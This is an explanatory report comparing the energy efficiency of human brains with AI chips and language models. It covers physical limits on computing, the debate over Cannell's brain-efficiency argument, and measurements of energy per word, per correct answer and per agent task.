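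| Extra effort, 1 W | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2042 | 2044 | 2038 | 2060 |
| Body, 100 W | 10^15 | 10^13 | 2028 | 2031 | passed | 2035 |
| Share of world energy use, 2,300 W | 10^15 | 4.3×10^11 | passed | passed | passed | passed |

The 20-watt figure is the right one for asking whether the brain is a better computer than a chip, but it understates the energy human thinking requires, because a brain needs a body. The 100-watt figure for the whole body is closer for deciding whether to keep a person alive for their thinking, though it is still too low because it leaves out food production and heating.

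The one-watt figure is the most favorable to human thinking. Even in 4-bit arithmetic, chips don't reach it until 2038. But it applies to people whose food and housing are already paid for, so we can't use it to show that people will earn enough to live on.

The 2,300-watt figure is the power used to support an average person in today's economy. By that measure, chips passed people by 2020 if brain-equivalent compute is 10^15 FLOP/s. If it is 10^17 FLOP/s, people are still ahead even by this measure, and Rubin's successors would pass them in 16-bit arithmetic in about 2035. An average American uses about four times as much energy, while people in the poorest countries use a small fraction of it, so 2,300 watts is not a minimum. It also includes energy for travel, entertainment and other things that have little to do with the ability to think.

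The comparison should also include overhead energy for both the machine and the person. Including the rest of the data center multiplies the chip's power by 2.5, which delays the crossover by almost three years at 40 percent growth. But people also need energy when they aren't working. Someone who works 40 of the week's 168 hours uses 4.2 hours' worth of energy for each hour of work, so a 100-watt body counts as 420 watts while working. Together, the two corrections slightly favor the machine, provided that it stays busy around the clock. If it runs at a third of its peak, they favor the person.

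### If growth slows

If computing per joule grows by 20 percent a year instead of 40, the wait to match a 20-watt brain nearly doubles. The crossover moves from 2036 to 2044 for 16-bit computing and from 2029 to 2032 for 4-bit. The delay is longer when the gap is larger, so if the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^17 FLOP/s, the 16-bit crossover moves from 2049 to 2069.

Growth of 20 percent a year is a little below the 26 percent in Epoch AI's slower estimate and more than twice the 16-bit rate since the H100, so it is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If 16-bit efficiency kept growing at 9 percent a year, chips would not match a 20-watt brain at 10^15 FLOP/s until about 2062. That date is probably too late for AI, because designers have been improving 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic instead. Starting from Rubin's 4-bit figure, even 9 percent growth gives a crossover in about 2038.

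If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, computers will most likely match its energy efficiency between 2029 and the mid-2040s. The earlier dates assume that 4-bit arithmetic is good enough. The later dates, especially those for a brain at 10^17 FLOP/s, assume that chips keep improving for decades, but silicon transistors may reach a physical limit before then.

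## Could physical limits stop chips before they pass the brain?

If silicon chips stopped improving before they reached the brain's efficiency, the brain would keep its advantage until someone built computers another way. The best available estimate of silicon's maximum efficiency is about 100 times the central estimate for the brain, but only about equal to the highest estimate for the brain.

### The Landauer limit

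In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces some heat. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0, whatever it held before. Afterward nobody can tell from the circuit whether the bit used to be a 0 or a 1, and thermodynamics requires the lost information to pass into the surroundings as heat. The least energy this takes is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to the energy of random motion. The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, comes from the two values a bit can have. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) calculates a limit of about 2.87×10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room. At that limit, one joule could erase about 3.5×10^20 bits.

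*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a logic gate in a real chip, a small group of transistors that does one logical step, uses a thousand to a million times the Landauer limit each time it switches. Part of the reason is reliability. Heat makes electrons move at random, so a switch that works near the limit often flips by accident. At six times the limit, it goes wrong about one time in fifty. At 56 times the limit, which is one electronvolt, it goes wrong less than once in 10^16 tries. The gates in a modern GPU switch about 10^19 times a second in total, so they need an even lower error rate.

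Moving data uses even more energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much.

### Where silicon runs out

Nearly all chips today use a transistor technology called CMOS. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the most operations per joule that any such chip could perform. It assumes 4-bit arithmetic and considers the energy a chip loses when it switches transistors, charges wires and leaks current.

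For switching, Ho and his colleagues started from the Landauer limit and added a margin for reliability, which gave 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per flip. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically flip in any one step, so an operation takes at least 30 flips. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them work on 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplication requires. They therefore allowed for up to 3,000 flips per operation. Multiplying the energy per flip by the number of flips gives the energy per operation, which implies a ceiling between 3.3×10^14 and 1.1×10^18 operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9×10^16.

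Wires lose energy because they hold charge. Each time the voltage on a wire changes, the chip has to fill or empty it. The energy per operation is

*E* = *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

where *C* is the capacitance of each meter of wire, *L* is the average length of a wire, *N* is the number of wires charged and *V* is the voltage. Capacitance per meter barely changed between 2007 and 2022, but the paper allows for a tenfold improvement. It assumes wires of 12.5 to 190 nanometers for each transistor, compared with about 240 in chips of 2023, and one wire for each flip. Voltage makes a large difference because the formula squares it. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the loss 49-fold. Transistors could in theory work at 0.036 volts, but the authors think that correcting the resulting errors would use up the savings.

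These inputs give a ceiling for wires between 2×10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule. The paper's table lists an upper end of 1.3×10^18, but its inputs multiply out to ten times that. The midpoint is close to the midpoint for transistors, so wires and transistors limit efficiency about equally.

Leakage doesn't matter in newer transistors, because the part that controls the current wraps around a thin fin of silicon and shuts it off much more completely. A chip of the H100's size would leak about 520 watts with an older type of transistor, three-quarters of the H100's rated power, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the newer type.

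Ho and colleagues combined the losses by repeatedly drawing random values from each range and adding the energy for transistors and wires. Their results center on 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five (roughly 10^15 to 2.4×10^16). Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9×10^14 operations per joule. That was about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, and the paper's summary estimates that efficiency could improve by 50 to 1,000 times.

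Nvidia's Rubin is still about 150 times below the efficiency ceiling in 16-bit arithmetic and about 270 times below it in 4-bit. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, Rubin's successors would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain 30 to 3,000 times ahead of current chips in sustained use, so a 150-fold improvement would be enough to catch up at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

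The table shows the ratio of the central ceiling to what a chip would need to match a person. A ratio below one means silicon would reach its limit before matching a person.

| Power counted for the person | Brain-equivalent FLOP/s | FLOP per joule to match | 4-bit ceiling, as a multiple | 16-bit ceiling, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 9,400 | 580 |
| Brain, 20 W | 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 94 | 6 |
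| Brain, 20 W | 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Extra effort, 1 W | 10^15 | 10^15 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, 4-bit chips would stall before matching the brain's efficiency only if their estimated ceiling were nearly three standard deviations too high. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, 4-bit chips have a roughly even chance of ever matching it, and 16-bit chips almost certainly never will with this technology, despite their projected crossover dates of 2046 to 2069.

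The ceiling is probably optimistic for a whole computer. The estimate mainly counts wires inside the arithmetic circuits, not the much longer ones to memory. It also reflects what physics seems to permit rather than what manufacturers expect to build. A 2022 industry roadmap predicted that the spacing between transistors would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, whereas the most favorable end of the range for wires assumes a spacing of 2.5 nanometers.

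### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Ho and his colleagues estimated how good chips could get. Jacob Cannell, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that no practical computer could be much better than a brain. He thinks the brain's trade-off between energy, speed and size is already close to the best possible for a computer that runs on about 10 watts.

Cannell summarizes the reasoning in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Any computer is a collection of tiny parts, and parts smaller than a few nanometers are impractical. Each part needs many times the Landauer energy to work quickly and reliably. He counts a wire as a row of these parts, each of which loses energy when it copies a bit to the next.

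Cannell puts the energy lost in wiring at one electronvolt, or about 10^-19 joules, for each bit and each nanometer. The brain has roughly 10^18 nanometers of wiring (a million kilometers), which carries about 10 bits a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives a wiring loss of one watt. Cannell then estimates that synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to do 10^14 to 10^15 low-precision multiplications a second. A computer with the brain's layout would therefore need at least one or two watts. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, only about 5 to 20 times that minimum.

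The same calculation shows why he thinks GPUs are a poor way to run a brain-sized network. A GPU keeps the network's weights in separate memory chips, about three centimeters away. Moving 10^15 bits that far would take 3,000 joules, enough to run a brain for two and a half minutes, and the GPU would have to repeat this for every step of the computation. A brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights.

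Cannell also suggests why neurons are a million times slower than transistors. A fixed supply of energy can run a small network quickly or a large one slowly, and he thinks a large, slow one was more useful to an animal.

### The objections

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired the essay but could not judge its physics, offered the $250 prize for checking it. More than 100 comments followed.

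Yudkowsky thought the conclusion failed a basic sanity check because he could not see how passing on a spike came within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit. For each spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane. The cell then has to pump all of them back. Each step is irreversible and produces heat.

Cannell replied that a synapse does more than pass on one bit. It stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. It multiplies in analog form, representing a number by an amount of charge, and small amounts are noisy. If *n* particles cross at random, their number varies by about the square root of *n*. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, therefore takes about 256², or 65,000 particles. On this view, the synapse needs the thousands of ions to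 multiply precisely.

That answers the objection only if the work has to be analog. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require it to be. By Cannell's method, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. The theoretical minimum for doing it digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less. Cannell responded that no known digital circuit comes close to this minimum, because a digital multiplier would need 10,000 or more transistors, each using about one electronvolt, plus the wires between them. Both could be right, since physics may allow a more efficient circuit than any that engineers know how to build.

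Another participant questioned whether thinking requires all those multiplications, much as Carlsmith does with his pocket calculator example. Cannell replied that this was a question about software, and that a GPU can waste operations too. But if a better design could do the same thinking with a hundredth of the synapses, the brain would be far from the best use of 20 watts, however efficient each synapse was.

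Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, disputed the wire calculation in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He argued that moving information has no minimum energy. The voltage in a short wire rises along the whole length at practically the same time, so the wire doesn't work like a row of parts copying bits to one another. Chip wires lose so much energy because they run at the voltage transistors need, about 500 millivolts, when a signal of about 0.7 millivolts could be read reliably. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the losses are several hundred thousand times larger than they have to be.

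In principle, engineers could put a voltage converter in front of each transistor, or replace transistors with switches that respond to a few millivolts. Byrnes knew of lab demonstrations of some of these ideas but was "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial chips. His rough estimate of losses in today's wires was close to Cannell's limit, but he considered this a coincidence because the two models calculate the figure from different causes.

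A commenter called spxtr tested Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimeter against a real product, a coaxial cable 100 meters long. If one watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out and the rest turns into heat. By the standard formula for channel capacity, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second. That works out to roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, about 200 times less than Cannell's bound. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on CMOS limits, came up with the test.

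Cannell conceded that calling the limit fundamental had been "regrettable". He had meant a trade-off between energy loss and size. Thicker wires lose less energy but take up more room, and a coaxial cable is enormously thicker than a wire on a chip. He also noted that the brain's thick, insulated fibers lose about as much energy per nanometer as copper wires on chips. Evolution and engineers had reached similar figures with completely different materials, which he took as evidence of a real barrier. When another commenter said calling these limits thermodynamic was misleading, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", since he had never meant to include computers that recover their energy.

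In July 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes of $150 each for Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, had promised to reward new technical arguments rather than decide who was right. But he said he had gone from being very sympathetic to Cannell's view to being "much more skeptical", and that the model of wires as rows of parts was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

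Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*). David Wolpert said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fiber (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*).

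*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a more recent paper, goes further than Cannell and concludes that the brain spends only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum on computing and communication. But that figure assumes that the brain does 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s and erases 128 bits per operation. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the minimum would be 0.0004 watts, and the 3 watts that the paper allots to this work would be about 8,000 times that minimum.

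### If Cannell were right

If the critics are wrong and no practical computer can do much better than a brain on the same power, machines would never become thousands of times more energy-efficient than people at thinking, and the brain would remain a good computer.

Such a limit would not give people a lasting advantage, however, because machines could still roughly match the brain's efficiency. Cannell says that computers are approaching the same frontier from a different direction, and he expects efficient AI hardware to become more like the brain. A machine that matched the brain at 20 watts would use a fifth of the 100 watts a whole person uses.

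The limit would not keep the number of machines small either. In the contest discussion, Cannell calculated that 5 terawatts, more than all the electricity the world generates, would power only 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. If each needed 20 watts, the same supply would power 250 billion, about thirty for every person alive.

Human thinking would keep an energy advantage only if chipmakers never learned to build hardware as efficient as the brain. That could happen if chips always had to fetch every weight from separate memory, but physics does not make that engineering failure inevitable.

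### Ways past the CMOS ceiling

The ceiling of 4.7×10^15 applies only to digital chips that erase information as they work and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Several other kinds of computer lack at least one of these features.

Reversible computers avoid erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate takes two inputs and produces one output, so the inputs often can't be worked out from the output. Reversible logic keeps enough information to run each step backward. Engineers combine it with adiabatic switching, which raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns the charge to the power supply for reuse.

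The startup Vaire Computing tested a chip of this kind, called Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports efficiency gains of 1.41-fold for an adder circuit and 1.77-fold for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. The adder's gain matches the 30 percent saving, since a 1.41-fold gain means using about 71 percent as much energy.

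Researchers demonstrated reversible logic in the 1990s, but Ice River was the first chip that also had the pendulum-like power supply on board, as the computer scientist Michael Frank explains in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. It is still far from an AI chip. It contains only simple circuits that Vaire chose not to optimize, according to eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. Its 1.41-fold gain is about what conventional AI chips achieve in one year at 40 percent annual growth.

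Adiabatic chips also have to run slowly to save energy. Vaire's cofounder Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip on half the power. By the same rule, a tenfold saving would take ten times as many chips, so the method makes sense only where electricity is expensive compared with hardware.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory next to the circuits that use it, and often by sending signals only when something changes. Avoiding the movement of data to and from memory could save more energy than any improvement in transistors, but most efficiency data so far come from AI accelerators in general. Olin-Ammentorp compared 170 of them with the brain's 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most fell below this range, but some came close to it or exceeded it by using 4-bit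 or 8-bit numbers, without copying the brain's design. He expects the gap to shrink and perhaps disappear within a decade.

Analog chips multiply by letting currents flow through adjustable resistors, which can take much less energy than switching thousands of transistors. Cannell cites designs that would do around 10^14 operations per joule, twice his central figure for the brain, but his list includes both measurements and predictions. Analog computing also has the noise problem he described for synapses. Each additional bit of precision takes four times as many particles, and he thinks digital circuits become better at around 8 bits.

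No one has yet shown that any of these machines can pass the CMOS ceiling, so if the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, its advantage could last for decades after silicon stops improving. But on the central estimate of the brain's computation, ordinary chips can pass the brain without any of these alternatives.

No known law of physics guarantees that the brain will stay more energy-efficient than machines. Even if every operation erased 128 bits, the Landauer limit would allow about 2.7×10^18 FLOP per joule, more than 500 times the highest of Carlsmith's figures for the brain. The brain is also a physical object that builds itself from ordinary materials at body temperature, so a machine could in principle be as efficient. If engineers couldn't reach that efficiency with silicon, they could try living neurons.

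## Who uses less energy for the same piece of work today?

Estimates of how many operations a brain does per joule span a factor of 10,000, so every comparison with a chip's FLOP per joule is at least that uncertain. Comparing energy per finished task avoids this problem, because you can measure the joules a person and a machine each use to write a page or solve an equation without knowing how many FLOP the brain did. It also reflects software improvements, which FLOP per joule leaves out.

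AI already uses less energy than a person for many short tasks. For long ones, which uses less depends on the model, how many people share the machine and how the energy is counted. The comparison is fair only if the person's and the AI's answers are equally good, and a result for one task may not hold for another.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and language models by the energy each uses per word. People in conversation speak at a median of about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules per word. A slow speaker at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules per word, and a fast one at 300 uses 4. He counts the brain's full power, not just the part it uses for language.

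One comparison of people and language models used public measurements of 12 models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. A word is about two tokens on average, so the comparison doubled the energy per token to get the energy per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

Larger models can lose that advantage. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports that one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used roughly 3 joules per token. That is about 6 joules per word, the same as a brain, and it excludes the energy used by everything in the data center other than the GPUs.

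Words are also a poor unit for measuring most work. Someone who takes four hours to write 1,000 finished words uses 288 joules of brain energy per word, almost 50 times as much as in conversation. A model that reasons before it answers may generate thousands of tokens that never appear in the answer.

Olin-Ammentorp's result holds only if the chip handles many requests together, which engineers call batching. He describes the energy per token as

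*E* = (*mb* + *k*) / *b*

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to load the model's weights once, and *m* is the extra energy for each request. The larger the batch, the smaller each request's share of *k*.

Yang and Armour measured the effect on a server with eight H100s. When it handled one request at a time, it generated about one-eleventh as many tokens per second, but its power draw fell by only a third. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, to between 9.8 joules for models that use 12 billion weights per token and 33 joules for one that uses 70 billion. That is about 20 to 66 joules per word, so a server like this uses 3 to 11 times as much energy per word as a brain when it serves only one person.

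A small model on a small chip can use less energy. For *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran a model with 4 billion weights on an iPhone 16 Pro. The phone's processor drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question, so each answer used about 350 joules, as much as a brain uses in 17 seconds. But only 38 percent of the answers were right, which raises the energy per correct answer to about 920 joules.

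### Energy per correct answer

Yang and Armour's main experiment comes closer to a fair test, because it measures both energy and accuracy. They ran 86 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on seven benchmarks. They kept the GPUs fully loaded with requests and recorded their power draw.

On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model got at least 80 percent right in 29 of the setups tested. The most efficient of these was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single workstation GPU, which used 1.5 Wh per correct answer. The least efficient was GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which used 50 Wh on a server with eight H100s. Better accuracy does not explain the gap, because even among setups with accuracy within five points of each other, the least efficient used at least 12 times as much energy per correct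 answer as the most efficient.

These figures cover only the GPUs. Google's measurements suggest multiplying them by about 1.7 to include other processors, idle machines and cooling, which gives a range of 2.6 to 85 Wh.

Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. In 12 minutes, a 20-watt brain uses 4 Wh and a 100-watt body uses 20 Wh. Contestants make mistakes, so the energy per correct answer is higher. The table shows this figure for someone who solves 12 of the 15 problems, which matches the models' 80 percent threshold, and for someone who solves five.

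| Power counted for the person | Wh per problem attempted | Wh per correct answer, 12 of 15 | Wh per correct answer, 5 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort, 1 W | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Brain, 20 W | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Body, 100 W | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Share of world energy use, 2,300 W | 460 | 575 | 1,380 |

The most efficient model uses 2.6 Wh, about half as much energy as the stronger contestant's brain and a tenth as much as the whole body. The least efficient model uses 17 times as much as the brain and more than three times as much as the body. So for this kind of problem, whether the person or the machine uses less energy can depend on the model.

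The comparison favors the machines in two ways. Some of the models came out months after the exams and may have seen the problems in training. The servers were fully loaded, which lowers the energy used per request. If handling one request at a time raised the best model's energy use 6.6-fold, as it did on average in the separate test, a correct answer would take about 17 Wh. That is more than the stronger contestant's brain uses per correct answer, but less than their whole body uses.

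Reasoning accounts for a large part of a model's energy use. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of setups that differed only in whether the model reasoned at length before answering. Across seven benchmarks, reasoning used 3.7 times as much energy on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. Eight of the pairs scored lower with reasoning. Many of the models with the largest drops had reached the output limit before they finished.

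Raising that limit improved the four retested models' scores on the 2026 exam by 7 to 25 points, but took up to 6.1 times as much energy. Tokens late in an answer used two to five times as much energy as early ones, partly because long answers make batching less effective. A person who thinks for twice as long uses twice the energy, so the machine's disadvantage grows on problems that need very long reasoning.

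### Everyday prompts and better software

Most people ask AI for something easier than competition mathematics. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and a whole body in 9 seconds. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips used 0.14, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02.

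The median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use, which Elsworth and colleagues say is a disproportionate share of the total. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a similar median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models on H100s. For queries 15 times as long, the estimate rises to 3.91 Wh, about what a brain uses on one AIME problem.

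Google's figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model improvements included using only a small part of a model's weights for each prompt and training small models to imitate larger ones. Chips alone, improving at 40 percent a year, would take more than ten years to produce a 33-fold gain. Part of the fall may have come from sending typical prompts to smaller models, so it measures the change in what Google's users received rather than progress on a fixed task.

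Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a fixed set of about a million questions to measure "intelligence per watt", the share of questions a model gets right divided by the average power the chip draws. Among models small enough to run on a personal machine, the best combination of model and chip scored 5.3 times higher in 2025 than in 2023. Improvements in models contributed a factor of 3.1, and improvements in chips a factor of 1.7.

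The models' contribution is the rise in accuracy from 23.2 to 71.3 percent. Accuracy on the same questions can rise by only another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100 percent. After that, models can improve only by giving the same answers with less energy.

Dividing by watts also leaves out time. A chip that draws the same power but finishes in half the time uses half the energy, but its intelligence per watt doesn't change. Per joule, the gain was 18-fold, with chips contributing a factor of 5.9 and models a factor of 3.1. The per-joule figure is better for comparing machines with people, because a slower worker uses energy for longer.

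Yang and Armour found much less progress. Energy per benchmark point showed no clear trend across the models they tested, which were released between July 2024 and August 2026. When a developer replaced a model with a new one of the same size, the median change was 3 percent. Without reasoning, the new models typically scored 7.6 points higher on about the same energy. Developers seem to have used much of the progress to make models more capable rather than to reduce the energy used per answer.

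The best models did improve on the oldest ones, however, by a factor of 5 to 32, depending on the hardware. In the main comparison, 61 of 82 setups used more energy than another setup that scored at least as well, typically about three to five times as much. Buyers could save that extra energy by choosing a more efficient setup that already exists.

### Long tasks

Much less is known about how much energy AI agents use to do work that takes a person hours. The companies that run the most capable models don't publish energy figures for each task, so researchers estimate them from token counts or measure weaker models on their own machines.

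Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, gave three models real bug reports from open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex fixed 81 percent of them at an estimated 29 Wh per attempt, or 36 Wh per bug fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 69 percent at 42 Wh per attempt, or about 60 Wh per bug fixed. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini fixed only 25 percent but used 2.3 Wh per attempt, or about 9 Wh per bug fixed.

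A programmer who needed an hour to fix one of these bugs would use 20 Wh counting only the brain, or 100 Wh counting the whole body. All three models use less energy than the body, and the smallest also uses less than the brain. But the estimates count only the tokens a model writes, and more than 99 percent of the tokens in the experiment were ones it read, such as code, instructions and its own earlier steps. Reading a token takes far less energy than writing one, but the models read so many that the true totals could be much higher.

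*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 752 requests from ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and for each token the model wrote, it read about 260 stored from earlier steps. The estimated energy use for all the requests rose from about 10 kilowatt-hours when only written tokens were counted to about 250 when re-reading was included.

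The low estimate is 13 Wh per request and the high one is 330 Wh, or 0.19 and 4.9 kWh over a working day. The engineer's brain uses 0.16 kWh in eight hours, and a 100-watt body uses 2.4 kWh in a full day. So the agent used either slightly more energy than the brain or about twice as much as the body, depending on the estimation method. Without the agent, the engineer might have needed several days to do each day's work, but nobody measured this.

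The truth probably lies between the two estimates. The low one assumes that re-reading uses no energy, which can't be true. About 90 percent of the high one comes from a formula that researchers had tested only on much shorter texts, and Vartziotis and colleagues place their figures toward the high end of the plausible range. They also estimate that starting a new conversation for each request would have saved up to about 60 percent of the energy, although the agent might then have had to find some of the information again.

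Direct measurements exist for models that run on local machines. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents used a median of 17 to 98 Wh per run, depending on the type of task. A human body uses that much energy in 10 minutes to an hour. Failed runs used up to 2.9 times as much energy as successful ones, because a stuck agent often kept working until it reached its limit.

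Failed attempts can account for most of the energy an AI agent uses. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) therefore proposes measuring AI energy use per successful goal instead of per token or request. A local coding agent in *AgentStop* (2026) used 3 Wh on a failed attempt but succeeded only 18.8 percent of the time. If its successful attempts used about as much, each success took 16 Wh once the failures are included. In *SWEnergy* (2025), one agent running a small Gemma model resolved no issues, so all of its energy was wasted.

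Using several agents together takes more energy than using one. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared using agents for software tasks with asking the same models a single direct question. On average, one agent used 1.2 times as much energy as the direct question, two used 3.1 times as much, and four used 6.4 times as much.

### The energy cost of learning

These figures exclude the energy used to train the model or raise the person. Sam Altman made his remark about 20 years of food in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. According to TechRadar, he was objecting to comparisons between the energy used to train a model and the energy a person uses to answer one question. *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark.

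Measured by the body's total energy use, people learn on far less energy than large models do. A 100-watt body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes as much energy as 25 years of human life, or about 22 megawatt-hours. The largest models take thousands of megawatt-hours to train, and one that took 5,000 would use as much energy as 285 people do from birth to age 20.

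Counting each person's full share of the world's energy use narrows the gap. At 2,300 watts per person, 20 years comes to about 400 megawatt-hours, so the energy used for the same model would equal that of only about a dozen upbringings.

Altman also wanted to count the energy used in the evolution of everyone who came before. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so to be consistent he would have to add those people's energy, and the energy used in their evolution, to the machine's total.

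The result changes because developers can train a model once and run copies of it on any number of chips, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. If training a model took 5,000 megawatt-hours and it answered a billion prompts a day for a year, training would add about 0.014 Wh to each prompt, or 6 percent of Google's median. If training a specialized model took 22 megawatt-hours and people used it only a million times, training would add 22 Wh to each use.

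The energy used to raise a person can be spread over only one career. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so a 20-year upbringing adds about 220 Wh to each hour of work, more than twice what the body uses during that hour. Counting training and upbringing therefore shifts the comparison in favor of widely used models, as Altman suggested, even though training a model takes much more energy than raising one person.

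People have a clearer advantage in learning on the job. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain uses new information immediately and has no separate training stage. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an AI agent keeps what it learns in notes or the conversation and has to re-read it at every step. Retraining the model would avoid the re-reading but take a lot of energy for something only one employer needs to know.

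### Where people still use less energy

The table converts the machine figures into how long a person would take to use the same amount of energy. Someone who finishes the work in less time uses less energy than the machine. The AIME figures include data-center overhead.

| Task | Machine's energy | Same energy, brain (20 W) | Same energy, body (100 W) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds | Elsworth and colleagues |
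| Query 15 times as long as usual | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Correct AIME answer | 2.6 to 85 Wh | 8 minutes to 4 hours | 2 to 51 minutes | Yang and Armour |
| Bug fixed by GPT-5.3-codex, written tokens only | 36 Wh | 1.8 hours | 22 minutes | Ruf and colleagues |
| Request to a coding agent | 13 to 330 Wh | 40 minutes to 16 hours | 8 minutes to 3.3 hours | Vartziotis and colleagues |

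Few people can write a useful reply to a typical prompt in 43 seconds, let alone nine. Machines running specialized software also use much less energy than brains on narrow tasks. At an H100's peak efficiency, the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 would use less than a thousandth of a joule per picture, while a brain uses 2 joules in the tenth of a second it takes to recognize one.

People are more likely to use less energy when a job is quick for someone who already knows the situation but requires an agent to read a lot first. An engineer who remembers why a program contains an odd line of code can answer a colleague's question in a minute, and the engineer's whole body uses less than 2 Wh in that time. An agent may have to search thousands of files to find the reason. People also use less energy on tasks that models rarely complete, because the energy used in failed attempts adds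 up.

The same is true of work that a large model can't process together with other requests. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of machines in the physical world, which have to react in time to unpredictable events and often have little power, cooling or bandwidth. A robot that runs its own large model can't spread the energy used to load the weights across a thousand users. A smaller model would use less energy if it could do the job.

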